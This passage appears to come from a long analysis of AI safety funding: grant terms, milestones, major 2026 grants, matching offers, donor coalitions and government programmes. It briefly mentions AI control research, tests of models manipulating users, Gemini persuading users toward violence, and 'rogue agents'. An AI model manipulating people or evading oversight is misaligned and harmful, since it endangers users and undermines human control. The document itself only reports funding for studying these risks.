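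Past forecasts offer limited help. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) examined 743 predictions by Open Philanthropy staff about their own grants. When staff gave events a chance of 10 per cent or less, their average guess was 6 per cent, but 12 per cent of the events happened, so these guesses were, if anything, too low. But staff usually scored their own predictions, and they spent only seconds or minutes making most of them. Many predictions were about things like whether a grantee would hire someone by a certain date, which is much easier to picture than a research breakthrough. There is even less evidence on long-range forecasts. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) found that past forecasts of ten years or more were often too vague to score.

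Donors also learn slowly from their own results. Twenty grants like this one would cost $3 million. If the 5 per cent guess is right, there is still a 36 per cent chance that all twenty fail. If the true figure is only 1 per cent, that chance rises to 82 per cent. Twenty failures should therefore make the donor doubt the guess more, but they can't show whether it was right. Even if it is right, the donor would need to make 59 grants, at a cost of $8.85 million, to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

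Another reason to demand more than break-even is that a donor who reads 100 proposals and funds the one with the highest estimate tends to pick a project they have overestimated. Asking someone else to make an estimate without seeing the first is an easy way to catch this.

### Project or general support

General support suits an organisation when the donor trusts its leaders and mostly likes its work. It lets the leaders drop a failing project without asking permission. Yield Giving, MacKenzie Scott's philanthropy, vets organisations quietly and then offers them an immediate gift for any use.

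A project grant makes more sense for one team inside a university or a large think tank, where other departments might otherwise get the money. Even then, tying the money to a person can be better than tying it to a detailed plan. Levine wrote that Open Philanthropy might make a grant conditional on particular people staying involved and in control.

### One year or several

The longest grant Levine describes is a five-year one to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre that was then new and needed to recruit senior people. He thought two or three years was often enough for small organisations, because their plans change quickly. Coefficient Giving's farm animal team has published more detailed terms than its AI teams, and *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience* gives two years as the standard grant length.

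A long commitment lets a director offer permanent jobs, sign a lease or a computing contract, and spend less time raising money. It matters most when the people the organisation wants to hire already have secure jobs. But the funder can't easily change its mind. Suppose a funder promises $1 million a year for three years, and there is a 25 per cent chance that after one year it would rather spend the remaining $2 million elsewhere. On average, the promise commits $500,000 to work the funder no longer prefers. In AI safety that chance could well be higher, since a new generation of models can make a research plan obsolete within a year.

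### Milestones

A milestone is a condition the grantee has to meet before the next payment. In the seed grant example, the donor could pay $50,000 at the start and the other $100,000 once the group has hired its researcher. The group has a 50 per cent chance of doing so, so the expected cost falls from $150,000 to $100,000 and the expected gain after costs rises from $350,000 to $400,000.

But a good candidate may refuse to leave a secure job for a group with only $50,000 in the bank. If that lowers the chance of hiring someone from 50 to 30 per cent, the expected value falls to $300,000, the average cost to $80,000 and the gain to $220,000. The milestone would then do far more harm than good. A donor can avoid this by promising the candidate's full salary in writing before the group makes the job offer, and paying it only if the candidate accepts.

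Milestones work best when they are largely within the grantee's control and both sides can easily tell whether they have been met. Paying for a positive research result is usually a mistake, because it gives researchers a reason to choose easy questions or exaggerate their findings.

### Notice before the money ends

Coefficient Giving's farm animal team aims to start reviewing a renewable grant at least three months before it ends. If the team decides not to renew, it often funds one more year at the same annual level, but doesn't guarantee this. It also makes a few experimental grants of up to $300,000, which it never renews, so those grantees know from the start that they will need other funding.

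If a funder starts considering a renewal only three months before a grant ends, the organisation could run out of money about a month before the new grant arrives. An investigation can take three months, approval can take another two weeks, and the median US nonprofit then waited 22 days for payment. Starting six months ahead would be safer, and a funder that already knows it won't renew should say so immediately.

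### Four large grants in 2026

Coefficient Giving's largest recent AI safety grants show how one funder makes these choices with a lot of money and little time.

| Recipient | Amount | Period | Conditions made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | Not stated | $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs |
| Redwood Research | More than $70 million | 2 years | None |
| Epoch AI | $68 million | 3 years | None |
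| Mathematical AI Safety Institute | $10 million | Not stated, described as initial | None |

**Resolution** started with a team that already had a track record. Resolution said at its launch that Geoffrey Irving had been chief scientist at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and that others came from the institute's alignment team or from Timaeus. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that only six weeks passed between the first conversation and confirmation of the grant. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) dates the nonprofit's founding to June and the announcement to the week of 10 July, so the talks must have begun by the end of May, before the nonprofit existed.

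The grant guarantees $108 million and makes about a third of the total conditional. This split is sensible because nobody could know in July how many strong researchers would join or how much computing they would need, and the guaranteed money still allowed the founders to offer secure jobs from the start. But a hiring target can tempt an organisation to take weaker candidates, and Resolution hasn't published what counts as success.

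The grant's added value is harder to judge than the team's quality. Many of these people were already doing alignment research, so the added value is the difference between what they will do together with far more money and what they would have done in their old jobs. The grant also helped draw staff away from a government institute. Resolution argues that the work needs a large group of researchers in close contact and a lot of computing power, which may be right. But Coefficient Giving is its only funder so far, so Resolution will have no other funder to rely on if Coefficient Giving loses confidence in it.

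**Redwood Research** will get more than $35 million a year on average. By July 2022, it had received about $9.4 million from Open Philanthropy. Redwood helped develop AI control, a set of methods for using an AI system safely even if it is trying to misbehave. Its chief scientist also helped investigate the Hugging Face hack. The large renewal is therefore based more on years of evidence about the team than on evidence that it can manage this much money.

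**Epoch AI** plans to roughly triple its capacity with its renewed grant, which averages about $23 million a year. A three-year term suits an organisation that tracks AI progress because its data become more useful the longer it collects them. Epoch's readers also need to trust its figures, which is a good reason for it to look for other funders during the grant.

Coefficient Giving approved its grant to **the Mathematical AI Safety Institute** in 12 days, the fastest of these cases. The institute's scientific director, Jacob Tsimerman, won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in July. The institute plans to bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with AI researchers, according to *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026). Spending the whole grant on one group of 30 would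 come to about $333,000 per professor, so it presumably also covers later groups or other costs.

Tsimerman's name should help to attract other leading mathematicians, and few people could replace him in that role. But a Fields Medal is not evidence that someone can run an institute, and Tsimerman had taken leave from his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI. Coefficient Giving approved the grant at the end of the 12 days, so it may have settled some of these questions before it paid.

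### Speed and the risk of error

A typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs active agreement from only one person besides the main investigator. The largest grants may need more, and the funder has not said how many people approved Resolution's grant.

The case for having few approvers is that each one may block good projects they don't understand. Toner describes a rule Open Philanthropy once used to handle this. At least half of a grantmaker's money had to go to grants that senior staff understood and supported. Up to 40 per cent could go to grants they could imagine supporting if they knew more, and up to 10 per cent to grants that met neither test. A donor who employs a grantmaker could copy this rule, since it leaves room for unusual ideas but limits how much one person can lose on them.

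Adding another reviewer is more worthwhile for larger grants. Suppose a reviewer has a 2 per cent chance of stopping a grant that would have achieved nothing. On a $50,000 grant, the review saves $1,000 on average, about the cost of one day's work by a grantmaker who costs $250,000 a year. On a $10 million grant, it saves $200,000, which would justify months of that person's time. For large grants, the main drawback is delay, which a funder can reduce by having the reviewer work while the lawyers make their checks.

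Another opinion is also worth more when a failed grant could hurt other people. A grant that achieves nothing wastes only the funder's money, but a funder can't undo the publication of a dangerous method or a campaign that makes lasting enemies.

When only two people decide on a grant, their friendships and past jobs matter more. AI safety is a small field, and many grantmakers know the applicants. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires investigators to update a list of close relationships and financial interests at least once a year and to tell approvers about any conflict. The legal team can recommend an independent reviewer or take the investigator off the grant. These rules help with ties to friends and former employers, but they help less when both colleagues share a mistaken view of what the field needs.

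The quick decisions were easiest to justify for Redwood and Epoch, because much of the investigation had already been done during years of earlier grants. For new organisations, making a fast first payment and deciding on the rest more slowly is usually better than choosing between speed and care. Coefficient Giving did something like this with Tsimerman's initial grant and Resolution's conditional $52 million, although $108 million is a very large first commitment.

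### How Founders Pledge explains its grants

Founders Pledge works on a much smaller scale. Its catastrophic risks fund gave $1.67 million to 10 grantees in 2025, according to its *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025). It generally reviews grants every quarter but can act sooner in urgent cases. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) gives a separate reason for each of five AI grants totaling about $1.16 million. Each explanation leaves open a question that a careful donor would want answered.

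| Recipient | Amount | Reason given | Question for a donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $500,000 | The EU's AI Office needs tests of whether models manipulate people before its enforcement powers begin on 2 August | Why couldn't FAR.AI use money it already had? |
| Apart Research | $200,000 | The same office needs measures of manipulation before the same date | Will the office use them? |
| EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 | Nobody can easily compare test results from different laboratories | Who will maintain the public dashboard afterwards? |
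| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $100,000 | Political support for the UK's AI safety work has weakened | How would anyone know that polling and press work had helped? |
| Future Matters | $301,600 | About 130 organisations need a way to coordinate | Why don't they pay for it themselves? |

The deadlines are the most convincing part of the case, because tests are much less useful once a regulator has chosen its methods. A $200,000 grant made quickly may therefore do more than $1 million made slowly. An earlier result also supports the FAR.AI grant. Founders Pledge reports that previous tests by FAR.AI led Google to make its Gemini model much less likely to try to persuade users to endorse mass violence.

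The case that the work depends on this funding is weaker. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* reports 2025 funding commitments to FAR.AI that are sixty times the size of this grant. That money may be restricted or already assigned to other work, but Founders Pledge doesn't say so. The Future Matters grant comes to about $2,300 for each organisation in its network, which most of them could probably afford. They may still not pay, since coordination is a public good, and in that case it makes sense for an outside donor to cover the cost.

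Relative to the size of the grants, Founders Pledge still explains its grants better than Coefficient Giving does. Coefficient Giving's September post gave only a few sentences to the Redwood grant, which is about sixty times as large as these five grants combined. By 2017 Coefficient Giving no longer wrote in detail about every grant, and by 2019 it no longer published its predictions about them. Founders Pledge doesn't publish odds of success either, even though its fund describes its approach as hits-based. A donor who wants to rely on either funder should ask what chance of success it assigned to a grant and what the strongest objection it considered was.

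## Bringing in other donors

Coefficient Giving provides more than half of the field's money, so its mistakes affect AI safety more than any other funder's. It has asked more donors to fund the field. A new donor can help by adding money, but may help more by making different decisions, or by coming from a different country or side of politics.

### The risks of one large funder

Coefficient Giving has said it made a mistake in responding slowly as progress in AI made technical safety research more productive. In October 2025 it was still catching up. It said it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been making independent grants in the meantime, but that fund gave away only about $15 million in 2025, so it can't have made up for much of the delay.

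Lawmakers may ignore a policy group because of who funds it, whereas a laboratory can run the same experiment with anyone's money. Coefficient Giving's early links with effective altruism have made it a target for people in the AI industry who think safety fears are exaggerated, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Policy groups also need donors who suit their politics or country, so Coefficient Giving usually advises donors separately instead of pooling their money, which would hide where it came from.

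### A second large funder or a bigger one

Economists call a market with only one buyer a monopsony. In a town with one employer, for example, workers accept lower pay because they have nowhere else to work. Grantees of a dominant funder are in a similar position. They can rarely refuse its terms, and they have good reason to plan work it will favor, even if they think other work matters more.

AI safety has a dozen other notable funders, but few of them could take over a large grant. Coefficient Giving will give Redwood Research more than $35 million a year. Replacing that would take more than half of what SFF expects to give in 2026, or over a third of Astralis's target for the year.

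A second funder as large as Coefficient Giving would do more for grantees' independence than doubling Coefficient Giving's size. Rejected applicants could apply to the other funder. A scandal at one funder, or a fall in its donors' wealth, would not threaten every grantee at once. The two could also specialise, since a $100,000 grant to a new group needs a quick decision and a $100 million grant needs much more checking.

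The argument for one large funder is that scale brings expertise. Coefficient Giving has by far the largest AI staff of any funder in the field and a decade of experience. A new funder would probably make worse grants at first and would have to recruit from a small pool. For example, the OpenAI Foundation hired the head of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme in July 2026, and Schmidt had not named a successor by November, according to Manifund. Separate funders also have to spend time talking to one another, or two of them may pay for the same work.

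Having more funders also gives a harmful project more chances to find a backer. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several people can act alone, the most optimistic person decides. Suppose a funder approves 60 per cent of good projects and 10 per cent of harmful ones. The table compares one such funder with five that decide independently.

| Arrangement | Good projects that get money | Harmful projects that get money |
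|---|---|---|
| One funder | 60% | 10% |
| Five funders, any of which can pay alone | 99% | 41% |
| Five funders, two of which must approve | 91% | 8% |

If any of the five can fund a project alone, harmful projects get through four times as often. If two must approve, the group does better than a single funder on both counts, but each project may need up to five investigations instead of one. Funders could save time by requiring a second approval only when a project might do serious harm.

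The improvement depends on the funders making different mistakes. If all five hire people with the same training and friends, they will tend to approve and reject the same projects, and their donors will be paying for five offices without getting independent judgments.

Coefficient Giving's annual commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding are on course to almost triple in 2026. This weakens another argument for new funders, that Coefficient Giving cannot grow fast enough to handle the money that AI wealth may bring. Staff time still limits it, so donations could exceed its capacity, but nobody knows how large they will be. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that he had basically no idea.

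New donors may also diversify the field's opinions more than its sources of money, because much of the expected funding is in shares of AI companies. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that a fall in the value of those shares would shrink the budget for examining AI just as the need for that work grew.

### How one gift can unlock another

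If a grantee limits the share of its income that comes from its main funder, gifts from other donors can allow that funder to give matching amounts. Suppose a group needs $10 million for the year and will take at most half of its income from its main funder. If other donors give $3 million, the main funder can add only $3 million, for a total of $6 million. Another $2 million from other donors would let the main funder add $2 million more, which would fill the budget.

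The size of the match depends on the limit. If the main funder can provide at most a share c of the group's income, then:

extra money from the main funder per outside dollar = c ÷ (1 − c)

At a limit of one half this is $1. It is 67 cents at 40 per cent and $2 at two-thirds.

The match ends when the budget is full. If others gave $6 million instead of $5 million, the main funder would need to give only $4 million, so the extra million would replace its money. The match also fails if the main funder doesn't want to give more. Donors should ask both the main funder and the grantee how much more the main funder would give because of their gift.

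The same rule applies when a donor leaves. If the donor who gave the last $2 million stops the following year, the main funder has to cut its grant by $2 million too, and the group's income falls from $10 million back to $6 million. A donor who fills this kind of gap should give plenty of notice before leaving.

### Real matches and empty ones

An advertised match changes nothing if the matcher would have given the same money anyway. Suppose a foundation offers to match gifts to a charity up to $1 million, and the public gives $400,000. If the foundation then gives only $400,000, the offer was real. If it gives the full $1 million regardless, the public's gifts brought in no extra money from the foundation. The foundation might also keep its word but give the remaining $600,000 to a similar charity, in which case the match matters a great deal to the first charity but hardly at all to the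 cause.

Jaan Tallinn has made conditional offers of both kinds. He offered Lightcone Commons $10 million for its first round if other funders gave $10 million. But the tentative amounts Manifund lists for other funders at launch already added up to about $14 million. If those funders gave that much, later donations would not have brought in any more money from Tallinn.

Tallinn's offer for a new SFF prize is more likely to add money to an extra donor's gift. The prize is for starting independently supervised inspections between leading AI companies. He will give at least $5 million, plus up to $5 million more at a rate of 1:2. This seems to mean $1 from him for every $2 from others, which would fit the advertised maximum of $20 million. If so, he would add $500,000 to a gift of $1 million, until others had given $10 million.

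SFF also uses matching pledges for small grants. In 2025 it recommended $200,000 for AI Safety Camp, a research training programme, including a $110,000 matching pledge, according to *General support of AI Safety Camp*, an entry in Longterm Wiki's third-party database. If nobody else had given, the programme could have lost more than half of the grant. Before responding to any match, a donor should ask what happens to the pledged money if it goes unmatched.

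### Whether matching persuades people to give

Karlan and List (2006), in *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?*, tested matching with a liberal US nonprofit that works on civil liberties. The nonprofit wrote to 50,083 previous donors, leaving out anyone who had given more than $1,000. A random two-thirds received an offer to match each dollar they gave with $1, $2 or $3. The others got the same letter without the offer.

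| Offer in the letter | Raised per letter, excluding the match |
|---|---|
| No match | $0.81 |
| $1 for each dollar | $0.94 |
| $2 for each dollar | $1.03 |
| $3 for each dollar | $0.94 |

On average, the offer raised 19 per cent more per letter and made people 22 per cent more likely to give. The differences between the three ratios were not statistically significant. Nearly all of the increase came from states that George W. Bush won in 2004, where revenue per letter rose by 55 per cent. None of the explanations tested, including income and earlier giving, accounted for this.

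The letters offering a one-to-one match brought in $10,431, about $1,400 more than the same number of ordinary letters would have. If the matching donors paid another $10,431, each of their dollars attracted only about 13 cents of extra giving. The offer therefore costs the matcher least if they were going to support the charity anyway, but it also misleads people most in that case.

A later experiment, reported in *Small matches and charitable giving* (Karlan, List and Shafir, 2011), used two mailings to nearly 20,000 previous donors and found only weak evidence that matches work. Across the whole sample, giving rose only after the match had expired. Active supporters tended to respond well, but lapsed donors either ignored the offer or reacted badly to it.

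These results are about people answering fundraising letters, so they are a poor guide to how someone decides where to put $1 million, or to how Anthropic's staff respond to a three-to-one match. The 2006 study also counted only gifts to one charity within a month, so it can't show whether people gave more in total or took the money from another cause. A grantee's limit on the share of its funding that comes from its main funder is a better reason to give than an advertised match, because gifts from others can allow it to accept more from that funder even if nobody becomes more generous.

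### Is outside money worth two to five times as much?

In 2025, Coefficient Giving claimed that outside donors could typically do two to five times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal grants, the least valuable ones it still makes. Some of Coefficient Giving's reasons do not support that ratio. One was that the whole field has too little money, but a general shortage also makes Good Ventures' next dollar more valuable. Another was that other donors could correct Coefficient Giving's blind spots. That is true, but Coefficient Giving cannot recommend a grant whose value it has failed to see.

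A better reason is that Good Ventures now turns down some work for reasons other than quality, so the best work it declines could be much better than the weakest work it funds. A commenter in *lukeprog's quick takes*, an online discussion started by Luke Muehlhauser, recalled that Good Ventures used to accept almost every grant its advisor recommended.

Limits on a main funder's share can also produce a high ratio, but only in some cases. Suppose a dollar does v times as much good at a group with such a limit as it does in Good Ventures' marginal grant. An outside dollar adds v directly. Under a one-to-one match, it also moves a Good Ventures dollar from a use worth 1 to a use worth v:

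value of the outside dollar = v + (v − 1) = 2v − 1

If v is 1, the match adds nothing, because Good Ventures has only moved money between two equally good uses. A ratio of 2 requires a v of 1.5, and a ratio of 5 requires a v of 3. So the claim is believable if Coefficient Giving knows of groups that cannot accept more of its money and are 1.5 to 3 times as good as its weakest grants.

Coefficient Giving's advice is free, according to its *Partner With Us*, but it still has an interest in the claim because each new client brings it more influence and its grantees more money. It was already advising more than 20 donors on AI safety and wanted more. Across all causes, it directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, more than twice as much as the year before, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. In its favour, the post that made the claim also pointed donors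 to Longview and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which advise donors independently.

No outside evaluator has checked the figure. GiveWell publishes detailed comparisons of global health charities, but a contributor writing on Longview's behalf in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (2025) agreed that AI safety has no equivalent. Longview makes its own cost-effectiveness estimates, so a donor could ask it to assess the same grants.

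Funding growth in 2026 has probably lowered the ratio. By Manifund's figures, Coefficient Giving's AI safety giving will rise about 2.4-fold from 2025, so its weakest grants should be worth less than before. But giving by the other main funders will rise about 5.4-fold, and they have probably taken many of the best opportunities that Good Ventures left. If the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the square root of each side's giving, a ratio between 2 and 5 becomes one between 1.3 and 3.4. If it is inversely proportional to the giving itself, the ratio falls to between 0.9 and 2.3.

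This rough calculation assumes the amount of good work stayed the same, and it exaggerates the growth of other funders because the 2025 figures leave some of them out. Coefficient Giving may also have lowered its standard for AI grants by more than the calculation assumes. It halved its global health threshold in 2026, according to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, but has published no comparable figure for AI.

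The claim is most likely to still hold for policy groups that need donors from a particular country or political background, since much of the new money doesn't meet that need. It is least likely to hold for well-known laboratories that several funders already support. Coefficient Giving is also shorter on staff time than on money, so a donor who can investigate grants without its help adds capacity that a donor who needs its advice does not.

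### How partnerships share money and decisions

**Astralis** asks its donors to give up control over its grants. It supported more than 15 grantees in its first 18 months. Its named grantees include the Singapore AI Safety Hub and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance. According to Manifund, it refuses donations from governments, from large AI companies and the people who work for them, and from political parties involved in AI policy.

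These rules should make Astralis a credible funder for policy work in Europe and Asia. They also exclude current staff of Anthropic and OpenAI, who may soon be among the largest new donors. No single donor dominates Astralis, so it should be able to survive losing one. But a donor who dislikes Astralis's choices can do little except stop giving.

**FAR.AI** raised money from several funders who each made their own decision. Its main supporters in 2025 were Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the AI Safety Fund. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes plans to use the money to double a team of 15 researchers, start a team that links technical research to policy, and train more than 20 fellows a year. FAR.AI argues that having several funders protects its independence and would help it survive a change in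 any one funder's plans.

That may be true, but FAR.AI has not published how much each funder gave. If one of them provided $24 million of the $30 million, the others would offer little protection. The five also overlap. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn among its backers, alongside Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, so money from Schmidt and Tallinn may have reached FAR.AI both directly and through the fund.

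The AI Safety Fund also shows how a partnership can fade. Its backers set it up in October 2023 with more than $10 million, and an outside body, the Meridian Institute, ran it. When Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, took over. The fund has announced no new grantees in 2026 and appears to be winding down. Partners who want a fund to last need to agree at the start who will run it if the first manager leaves and when they will decide whether to add money.

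**Humanity AI**, a group of ten US foundations including Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla, plans to spend $500 million over five years. According to MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*, it aims to give people a stake in the future of AI, and its members fund work on the arts, labour, democracy, education and security. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025) describes the aim as reducing AI developers' influence over how the technology evolves. These goals are much broader than preventing severe harm, although they overlap with it on security.

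Members make some grants individually, after hearing from the group, and others jointly, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Big Philanthropy teams up to take on Big AI*. The pooled fund is small so far, at about 4 per cent of the $500 million. By May 2026 it had a little over $18 million, of which $8 million had gone to 12 grantees and $10 million was for an open call, according to Cummings (2026), in *10 of the Biggest U.S. Foundations Just Pooled $18 Million*, a blog post from a company that serves grant seekers.

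Keeping most of the money separate probably makes it easier for ten foundations with different missions to stay together. It also makes the headline figure hard to interpret, because a member could count grants it would have made anyway. An AI safety donor could still work with this coalition, or with a smaller European one, on a shared concern. The European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* describes grantees who have fought discrimination and biometric surveillance, so the fund could suit a safety group only if the group's work also served those aims.

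Joint decisions carry a risk for grantees too. On 3 October 2026, three days after publishing the results of its first round with two funders, SFF withdrew one recommendation because it objected to the recipient's public statements. The funders said they would not pay the rest of the grant. In a joint round, one objection can lose a grantee all of the money, while a grantee with several separate funders may offend one and keep the others.

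### Advice for a new donor

New donors who want to add judgement as well as money should form their own view before they hear Coefficient Giving's. They could choose two or three organisations, write down how much they would give each and why, and then ask the larger funders what they think. If a larger funder turned down one of the organisations because it feared the work would do harm, donors should find out exactly what the worry was and get another opinion before giving.

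Donors whose identity matters to a policy group should give openly. A conservative donor who gives through a donor-advised fund adds nothing to the group's standing with conservatives if the public record shows only the host charity's name. The donor should also ask whether the group wants the attention, since a well-known name can attract opponents as well as allies.

Donors who can give tens of millions of dollars a year may do more good by paying for more grantmakers than by adding to an existing budget. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund expects to give away about $40 million in 2026 with roughly one full-time employee. A donor could offer to pay for a second employee, or start a separate fund and recruit people who have vetted grants in public health, security or science. These recruits would take longer to learn the subject than someone hired from another AI safety funder, but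 would be more likely to notice what existing funders have missed.

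## Working alongside governments

Governments can make laws, punish companies that break them and use secret intelligence about hostile states and terrorist groups. They can also raise far more money than any group of donors. Donors can decide faster, back untested ideas and pay for criticism of the government, such as a study of a ministry's failure to regulate AI, which the ministry itself is unlikely to fund.

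Governments can make grants quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests the most powerful AI models before their release, opened a Challenge Fund in 2025 for grants of £50,000 to £200,000. UK AISI's *Grants* sets out a timetable totalling 8 to 10 weeks from application to decision, only slightly longer than the Transformative AI Fund's normal 6 to 8. The payment terms are a bigger obstacle. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after the grantee reports on its milestones, so a new nonprofit without savings could win a grant and still be unable to pay its first salaries. A donor could solve that problem with a small advance.

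### "Gaps, not gulfs"

Harvey Fineberg, retired president of the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, says of cuts to US government science funding that philanthropies can "fill gaps, not gulfs". According to Physics Today's *Philanthropies selectively mitigate damage from lost federal science funding* (2026), US universities and nonprofit institutes had nearly $115 billion for basic and applied research in 2023. Foundations and other nonprofits provided about 15 per cent of it, or roughly $17 billion. Income from older gifts, such as university endowments, brings the philanthropic share to about 21 per cent.

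President Trump's proposed budget would have cut federal funding for such research by 37 per cent. If the federal government pays for about half of the $115 billion, that cut would remove some $21 billion a year, more than all the foundations gave. Congress kept the budget nearly flat instead. Meanwhile, the foundations had picked narrow problems. Moore set aside $55 million for about 400 postdoctoral researchers, and the much smaller Research Corporation for Science Advancement gave $800,000 to 11 scientists whose funding had stopped or was late.

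The proportions are very different in AI safety. In October 2026 the British government promised AISI an extra £120 million (about $160 million), according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution was the same size. techUK, an industry body that had lobbied for more AISI funding, puts the whole AI security package, including biosecurity and cyber defence, at more than £415 million in *Budget Bytes* (2026). Even that is less than a third of the $1.85 billion that the main AI safety funders expect to give in 2026.

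So Fineberg's rule doesn't fit AI safety research well, at least for now. Donors already pay for a large part of it and could replace a cancelled British grant programme without much difficulty. The rule fits legal authority much better, because donations can't give a nonprofit the power to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

### The Alignment Project

AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million, and the project had £27 million by February 2026. The backers include the British, Canadian and Australian governments, the philanthropies Schmidt Sciences and Renaissance Philanthropy, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, several investors, and the companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The only individual contribution published is OpenAI's £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, so outsiders can't work out how much of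 the money came from governments.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first funding round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 won grants. The winners come from only 8 countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. One project, led by economists at Yale and MIT, applies the theory of incentives to controlling AI systems.

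The average is £450,000 a project, but the cash average may be lower. The UK government said at the launch that Amazon would provide up to £5 million in computing credits, and the £27 million may include them.

This arrangement suits a donor who trusts AISI's judgement and has few staff. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company's money does not influence the selection and only pays for more of the projects that reviewers had already vetted. At the average grant size, £5.6 million would pay for about 12 projects. The 41 shortlisted proposals that were not funded would also be a good place for another donor to look, if AISI and the applicants agreed to share them.

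Some of the project's advisers have interests of their own. Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, which won one of the grants, and Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. UK AISI says the advisers guide the project's direction and research focus, which is different from choosing grants. A donor should still ask whether any adviser saw the proposals and who was recused from discussing them.

The project has also proved less permanent than it looked. In February the government said that a second round would open in the summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said that AISI was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. AISI gave no reason. Geoffrey Irving and some of its alignment researchers had left to start Resolution, which may or may not be related. Researchers who planned around the second round now have to find other funding,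 just as they would if a foundation had cancelled a round.

### The multi-agent safety call

In June 2026 five funders offered up to $10 million for research on what happens when AI agents from different organisations interact. The five are Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google's charitable arm Google.org, the Cooperative AI Foundation, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency that backs high-risk research. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) gives the example of agents setting off an unpredictable burst of economic activity, which testing each model alone would miss.

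Schmidt Sciences runs the process, and the funders consider the applications together. One or more of them fund each chosen project and can add their own conditions. Applicants could ask for up to $300,000 or for $300,000 to $1 million, so the money would cover 10 of the largest projects or at least 33 of the smaller ones. Applications closed on 8 August. The funders promised to make decisions in the autumn but don't seem to have announced any awards by the start of November.

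The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* selects projects partly for "philanthropic fit", which requires applicants to show that a market, coordination or incentive failure makes companies unlikely to solve the problem. This test applies the public-goods argument to individual projects, and other funders could copy it. It is particularly useful here because Google sells AI agents and would benefit from research that makes them safer to use.

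This call lets each funder keep more control than the Alignment Project does, but it leaves the grantee with less certainty. Schmidt Sciences normally pays one year at a time and doesn't guarantee the next year, though it can pay more in advance where a university's rules require it. It also limits overheads to 10 per cent of its grants, so a university that charges more has to cover the difference.

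### Paying for the first version

Donors and governments can also fund research in sequence without signing an agreement. Cynthia Friend, president of the Kavli Foundation, told Physics Today that researchers need a proof of principle before they can win federal money, and that philanthropies can pay for that proof.

In AI safety, Coefficient Giving supported Percy Liang at Stanford University to create Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises that test how well an AI model can find and exploit security weaknesses. The US and British AI safety institutes used it in their joint test of OpenAI's o1 model before the model's release in 2024. Coefficient Giving also supported LAB-Bench, a set of biology tasks that testers use to look for biological risks. It supported Redwood Research's early work on AI control too, which AISI later took up.

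In each case the donor alone chose the first project, and the public institute decided later whether the result was useful. The institute's choice is better evidence of usefulness than the funder's own praise, because the institute could have used something else. But Coefficient Giving picked these examples to persuade other donors, and it didn't say how many of its projects no government adopted. AISI might also have built a similar test itself, perhaps a year later.

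Adoption doesn't end the need for money either. By early 2026 Anthropic's best model could solve nearly all of Cybench, so testers needed something harder. Mark Raizen, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, complains that foundations lose interest once an idea has worked, while federal agencies renew good projects. A donor who pays for a new test should therefore ask early which public body might maintain it, and set aside money for a second version in case none will.

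### A publicly funded alternative

AI Forge is a joint programme of the US defence research agency, DARPA, and the US National Science Foundation. It covers much of the same ground as donor-funded safety research: understanding how AI models reach decisions, keeping them under control and making them resist attack. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) says that AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies agreed on 15 research challenges. Few foundations could bring those people together, and some of the officials know about threats that foundations will never hear of.

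The table compares it with the two joint programmes.

| Programme | Who pays | Who chooses | Largest grant | Awarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Governments, companies, philanthropies and investors | AISI, with outside reviewers and a moderation board | Normally £1 million | 60 projects in February 2026 |
| Multi-agent call | Two philanthropies, Google DeepMind, Google.org and ARIA | The funders | $1 million | None announced by November 2026 |
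| AI Forge | US government | A Governing Council | $1.5 million in the first cycle | No active projects in late August 2026 |

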